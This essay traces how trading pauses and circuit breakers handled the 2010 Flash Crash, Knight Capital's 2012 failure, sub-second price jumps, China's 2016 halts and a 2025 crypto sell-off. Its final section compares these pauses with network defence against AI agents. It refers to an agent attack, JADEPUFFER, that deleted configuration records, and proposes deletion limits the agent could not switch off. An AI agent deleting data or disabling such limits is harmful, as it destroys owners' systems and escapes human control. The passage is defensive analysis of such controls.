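Stock and futures exchanges have relied on trading pauses since the late 1980s. When prices fall too fast, software stops trading so that people can look at what is happening before it resumes. Most of the failures that led to these pauses were accidents rather than attacks, but exchanges record every trade, so the timing of the failures is known unusually precisely.

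### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large US companies dropped 900 points in less than five minutes, then recovered most of the loss in the next 15 (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012, *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*). In a joint report that September, the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), traced the start of the drop to one large automated sale by a group of mutual funds. The funds were selling E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index.

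| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The funds' program begins to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The futures price falls about 3% in four minutes |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | The price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The futures exchange pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to rise |
| About 2:51 | The funds' program finishes |
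| About 3:00 | Most shares trade near their earlier prices again |

The program was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High volume usually means plenty of buyers, but much of the volume that afternoon came from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. In the 14 seconds before the pause, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, because they were mostly trading the same contracts among themselves. By then the price was falling about nine times as fast as in the previous four minutes.

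Someone who noticed the fall at 2:41 had four and a half minutes before the futures price reached its low, while someone who noticed at 2:45 had 28 seconds.

Individual shares kept falling after the futures had steadied. Many trading firms' systems paused automatically when prices moved strangely, and staff then had to decide whether to resume trading. Some firms withdrew altogether. These firms were the usual buyers, so ordinary investors' sell orders could sometimes be matched only with placeholder bids, and shares in a few well-known companies sold for a cent each.

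After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel every trade made at a price 60% or more away from the security's price at 2:40. That covered more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. These trades could still be reversed for hours after the crash, so people had time to discuss them. But an investor who had sold at 59% below the earlier price was stuck with the loss. Traders who didn't know during the crash which trades would stand also had a reason to stop buying.

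### How five seconds could help

Nobody can investigate a market crash in five seconds. The pause probably helped by interrupting a chain reaction among programs.

Part of that chain consists of stop-loss orders, standing instructions to sell if the price drops to a certain level. Each sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next one. The exchange's software paused trading because the waiting stop-loss orders would have carried the price outside a preset range. According to the Institute for Financial Markets (2011), traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange completed no trades.

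In a hypothetical market, buyers send 1,000 orders a second, ordinary sellers send 500, and programs that sell when the price falls send another 1,000. Sell orders exceed buy orders by 500 a second, so the price keeps falling. If a pause holds the price still, the programs stop sending orders. Buy orders then exceed sell orders by 500 a second, so the surplus reaches 2,500 after five seconds.

CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, told Congress that the futures stopped falling at the pause while the share market, which had no such pause, kept falling steeply. The company was defending its own system, but the comparison is still useful evidence. It isn't conclusive, because firms were also withdrawing one by one from the share market, and bargain hunters might have bought the futures at that price anyway. The futures market was still fragile when it reopened. The industry association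 FIA reports CFTC findings that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal after the pause, but that far fewer orders were waiting than before.

Advisers to the two regulators thought the five-second pause had worked well but could be too short after a major event, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. Traders would then need time to work out what the news meant.

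### The dispute over the cause

Researchers still disagree about why the crash happened. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* reports that Waddell & Reed, the fund manager Reuters had named as the seller, said in its defence that its 75,000 contracts were just 1% of the 5.7 million traded that day. The day's total is the wrong comparison, because the firm's selling program made its sales in about 20 minutes and aimed for a much larger share of trading while it ran.

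Nanex, a company that sells market data, blamed delayed price feeds and floods of orders instead. According to Golub and colleagues, Nanex found that the program waited for buyers to accept its price and made most of its sales after the low. The regulators' figures partly support this, showing that the program sold about 35,000 contracts before the low and 40,000 after it. But the 35,000 contracts were worth about $1.9 billion, which is a lot to sell into a falling market even when waiting for buyers.

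Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined records of individual futures trades and found that the high-frequency traders didn't change their trading pattern when prices fell. This counts against the idea that they suddenly began driving prices down, but a pattern that is harmless on an ordinary day can add to the selling pressure when one trader is selling a very large amount.

*The Flash Crash*, a paper in *Management Science*, points to a breakdown in arbitrage, in which traders buy in one market and sell in another, normally keeping prices in the two together. Without arbitrage, a large seller has to rely on the buyers in a single market. In INSEAD Knowledge, a co-author writes that the shares whose prices first diverged between exchanges were also the first to crash. The paper calls its evidence suggestive, and the divergence could have been an early symptom of whatever drove the buyers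 away. US prosecutors alleged another contributing cause in 2015, when they charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders he meant to cancel. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders.

Exchange staff could hardly have determined the cause in the four and a half minutes before the low. The futures exchange could still pause trading because its rule depended on the price rather than the cause.

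### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, had much more time than the futures exchange and still lost over $460 million. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes how a technician failed to copy new software to one of eight servers. That server still held old code, unused since 2003, which a setting in the new software accidentally switched on. The old code no longer registered when a customer's order was complete, so it kept sending more orders.

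Before the market opened at 9:30 a.m., Knight received 212 small customer orders that would set off the fault. Once trading began, its system turned them into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight took about 45 minutes to stop it. By then the company had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owed about $3.15 billion of others it had sold without owning.

The first sign of trouble had come at 8:01, when an internal system began sending staff emails that named the old code. It sent 97 over the next hour and a half. Assuming it took a minute to disconnect the server, Knight would have had 88 minutes to decide before the first faulty trade if someone had understood the first email. But the company hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

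At the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account, which had a limit of $2 million. At its average rate over the next 45 minutes, Knight would have passed that limit in less than a second, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit either, so the person watching had to know it.

Knight's engineers then tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They misdiagnosed the fault and removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, so all eight servers were then running the old code.

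Knight lost an average of about $10 million for each minute of faulty trading. Suppose disconnecting the system for five minutes would have cost $1 million in lost business, while five more minutes of faulty trading would have cost $51 million. By the earlier formula, C / (C + L), disconnecting would have been worthwhile once the chance of a serious fault exceeded about 2%. The staff at the opening must have thought a serious fault was more likely than that, but they had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect, and apparently nobody did so on their own authority.

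Knight already had automatic stops in one of its trading groups, where strategies shut down when they exceeded set limits on profit and loss. It had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market. The SEC found that Knight then prevented the same error from recurring but did not consider what other errors could cause bad orders.

Most prices hadn't moved far enough for trades to qualify for cancellation, so exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks, which helped Knight little. The company also paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under a rule that requires brokers to control such risks (SEC, 2013).

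### Price jumps too brief for people

Some trading failures end before a person could notice them. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for moves of more than 0.8% that took less than 1.5 seconds and included at least ten steps in the same direction. They found 18,520, or roughly a dozen per trading day.

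For comparison, they cite evidence that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate. Golub and colleagues studied 5,140 of these jumps, from four very volatile months, which lasted 413 milliseconds on average. Even with an instant alert and an instant response, a person as quick as the grandmaster would act about a quarter of a second after the average jump had ended.

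Johnson and colleagues also found that the sizes of jumps lasting less than about a second followed a different statistical pattern from those of longer jumps. They interpret this as a shift from a market of people and machines to one in which machines alone set the price. Critics accept that the jumps are very short but dispute this explanation.

- Golub and colleagues blame market rules. About 68% of the jumps in their sample began with a kind of order that a trader sends to one exchange for immediate execution, even if more shares are available elsewhere. Such an order can use up all the reasonable offers on that exchange.
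- Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2017), in *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes*, found that in about 60% of jumps, a single large order moved the price by at least 0.5%. A person could have placed that order. Their data recorded times only to the second, which makes the order of events less certain.
- Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, attribute many jumps to brief shortages of waiting orders, whoever is trading.

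The jumps have continued. Henrichs and colleagues counted 526 in 100 heavily traded shares in 2014 and 1,461 in a similar group in 2021. American Airlines had 444 of the 2021 jumps on a single day during a buying frenzy. Without those, the count still almost doubled.

The dispute affects what regulators should change, but not how much time people have to respond. One person's careless order can move a price in half a second, which leaves as little time to decide as if two programs had caused the move. The damage is usually small, and some of it reverses quickly. In Braun and colleagues' data, about a quarter of the jumps had almost disappeared after one more trade, but about 30% had reversed by less than a fifth even after many trades. The practical defence is to set limits in advance and have the exchange refuse any trade outside them.

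### Today's circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is a rule that stops trading when prices move too far. The main US rules for shares date from after the Flash Crash:

| What stops | Trigger | Length of the pause |
|---|---|---|
| All US shares | S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close | 15 minutes |
| All US shares | S&P 500 falls 13% | 15 minutes |
| All US shares | S&P 500 falls 20% | Rest of the day |
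| One large company's share | Price stays for 15 seconds at a limit, normally 5% from its recent average | 5 minutes, or longer if orders are badly unbalanced |

The 7% and 13% rules don't apply after 3:25 p.m. The limit for a single stock moves with its average price over the previous five minutes, and exchanges reject trades beyond it even before a pause begins.

Software triggers these pauses at thresholds people chose beforehand, without waiting for approval, which leaves almost the whole pause for thinking. Traders can use the 15 minutes to read the news, telephone clients and withdraw orders. Trading then restarts with an auction, in which the exchange collects orders and finds the single price that matches as many as possible. The exchange that lists a share can delay its reopening if buyers and sellers are still too far apart.

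Some futures markets also automate the decision to resume trading. CME Group's *Velocity Logic* describes a test of the price at which trading would resume. If that price is outside an allowed range, the pause continues for another interval, up to a set number of times. A person can still change an order during the pause.

### How well the pauses have worked

On 24 August 2015, the rules for single shares stopped trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. US markets had opened sharply lower after a crash in China, but the S&P 500 never reached the 7% threshold. Many of the halts hit exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a share themselves. Traders normally work out what such a fund is worth from the prices of the shares in it. Many of those shares had not yet opened or had stopped trading, so traders couldn't tell whether a fund was cheap. Halting shares individually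 had removed information that people needed to use the pauses well. Some funds fell by more than 30% while the index was down about 5%.

The market-wide rule worked more smoothly in March 2020, when the coronavirus pandemic set it off four times:

| Date | Halt began | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | Within seconds of the opening | −12.0% |
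| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

The index never reached the 13% threshold, but on two of the four days it closed well below the level at which trading had stopped. The pandemic was real, and traders who understood it better after 15 minutes could reasonably decide to sell, so the further falls don't mean the pause failed.

A badly designed pause can make selling worse. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and ended the day's trading after a 7% fall. On 7 January, shares fell 5% within 15 minutes of the opening. When trading resumed, the fall reached 7% within a minute or two, and the market closed for the day before 10 a.m. Regulators suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days. Economists use the term "magnet effect" for what happens when investors who fear being locked in sell before a halt and so bring it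 closer.

The small gap between China's two thresholds probably made the rush worse, because everyone knew after the first halt that the second was close. The US gap is three times as wide. An industry group that reviewed the March 2020 halts found little sign of a magnet effect, although its members included the exchanges that run the system.

Circuit breakers also miss emergencies that their rules don't cover. On 7 April 2025, as share prices fell worldwide over new US tariffs, a ten-minute halt in Japanese share futures worked as intended, though the Nikkei index still closed almost 8% lower. In New York that morning, a false report that the president was considering a 90-day delay to the tariffs helped swing the S&P 500 from a loss of 4.7% to a gain of 3.4%. The index fell back after the White House denied the report. The market-wide circuit breaker didn't trigger, because it responds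 only to falls of at least 7%.

### A market with no common pause

Cryptocurrency trading had no market-wide pause when prices fell on 10 October 2025. After President Trump announced a further 100% tariff on Chinese goods, bitcoin fell by more than 10% and trading platforms forcibly closed over $19 billion of positions within a day, according to the data company CoinGlass. That figure is the total size of the positions, so the traders' own losses were smaller.

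Forced sales spread much as stop-loss orders do. Suppose a trader puts up $1,000 and borrows $9,000 to buy $10,000 of bitcoin. A 10% fall would wipe out the trader's money, so the platform's software sells the bitcoin a little before that point to protect the loan. The sale lowers the price, which can trigger another trader's forced sale. This can happen at any hour, so a sleeping trader can lose the whole $1,000 without deciding to sell.

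A single platform can stop trading, but its customers then cannot sell or add money while prices keep moving elsewhere. Competing platforms in different countries have little reason to stop together. Prices also drifted apart between platforms. One token designed to be worth a dollar fell to about 65 cents on Binance, the largest platform, but stayed close to a dollar elsewhere. Binance later paid about $283 million to customers who had lost money through such failures. People made this decision after the event, as with the cancelled trades of 2010, but it depended on one company's willingness to pay.

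### What computer networks lack

An exchange can pause trading effectively because every trade on it goes through one system. Few defenders have that much control over an attack. A company can isolate its own workstations automatically, but an intruder may also be working through a supplier or a stolen cloud account, and nobody can pause the internet. A company testing its own AI agents has control closer to an exchange's. OpenAI, for example, has an order that halts a job within 35 seconds.

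Pauses also need an agreed trigger. In a market, the price is public and measures much of the harm directly. A network has no single equivalent, but a company can set limits on particular kinds of harm. If the owner of the database that JADEPUFFER attacked had required a second person to approve any deletions beyond 100 an hour, and the agent couldn't switch off that limit, it would have had to stop after deleting 100 of the 1,342 configuration records. This rule would help much less against a thief who copies a few files a day.

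Exchanges can sometimes cancel a trade because both sides accept the exchange's records and the money can still be recovered. A market pause can therefore come slightly late, but a network pause has to come before an attacker copies a document, because no authority can cancel the theft.

A trading halt also stops the trader who caused the trouble, whereas an intruder with access to five other machines can keep going after defenders isolate one. Isolating it may also reveal that the defenders have noticed, which gives the intruder the same reason to hurry as the Chinese investors who expected the market to close. This is another reason to close all of an intruder's ways in at once, as Unit 42 recommends.
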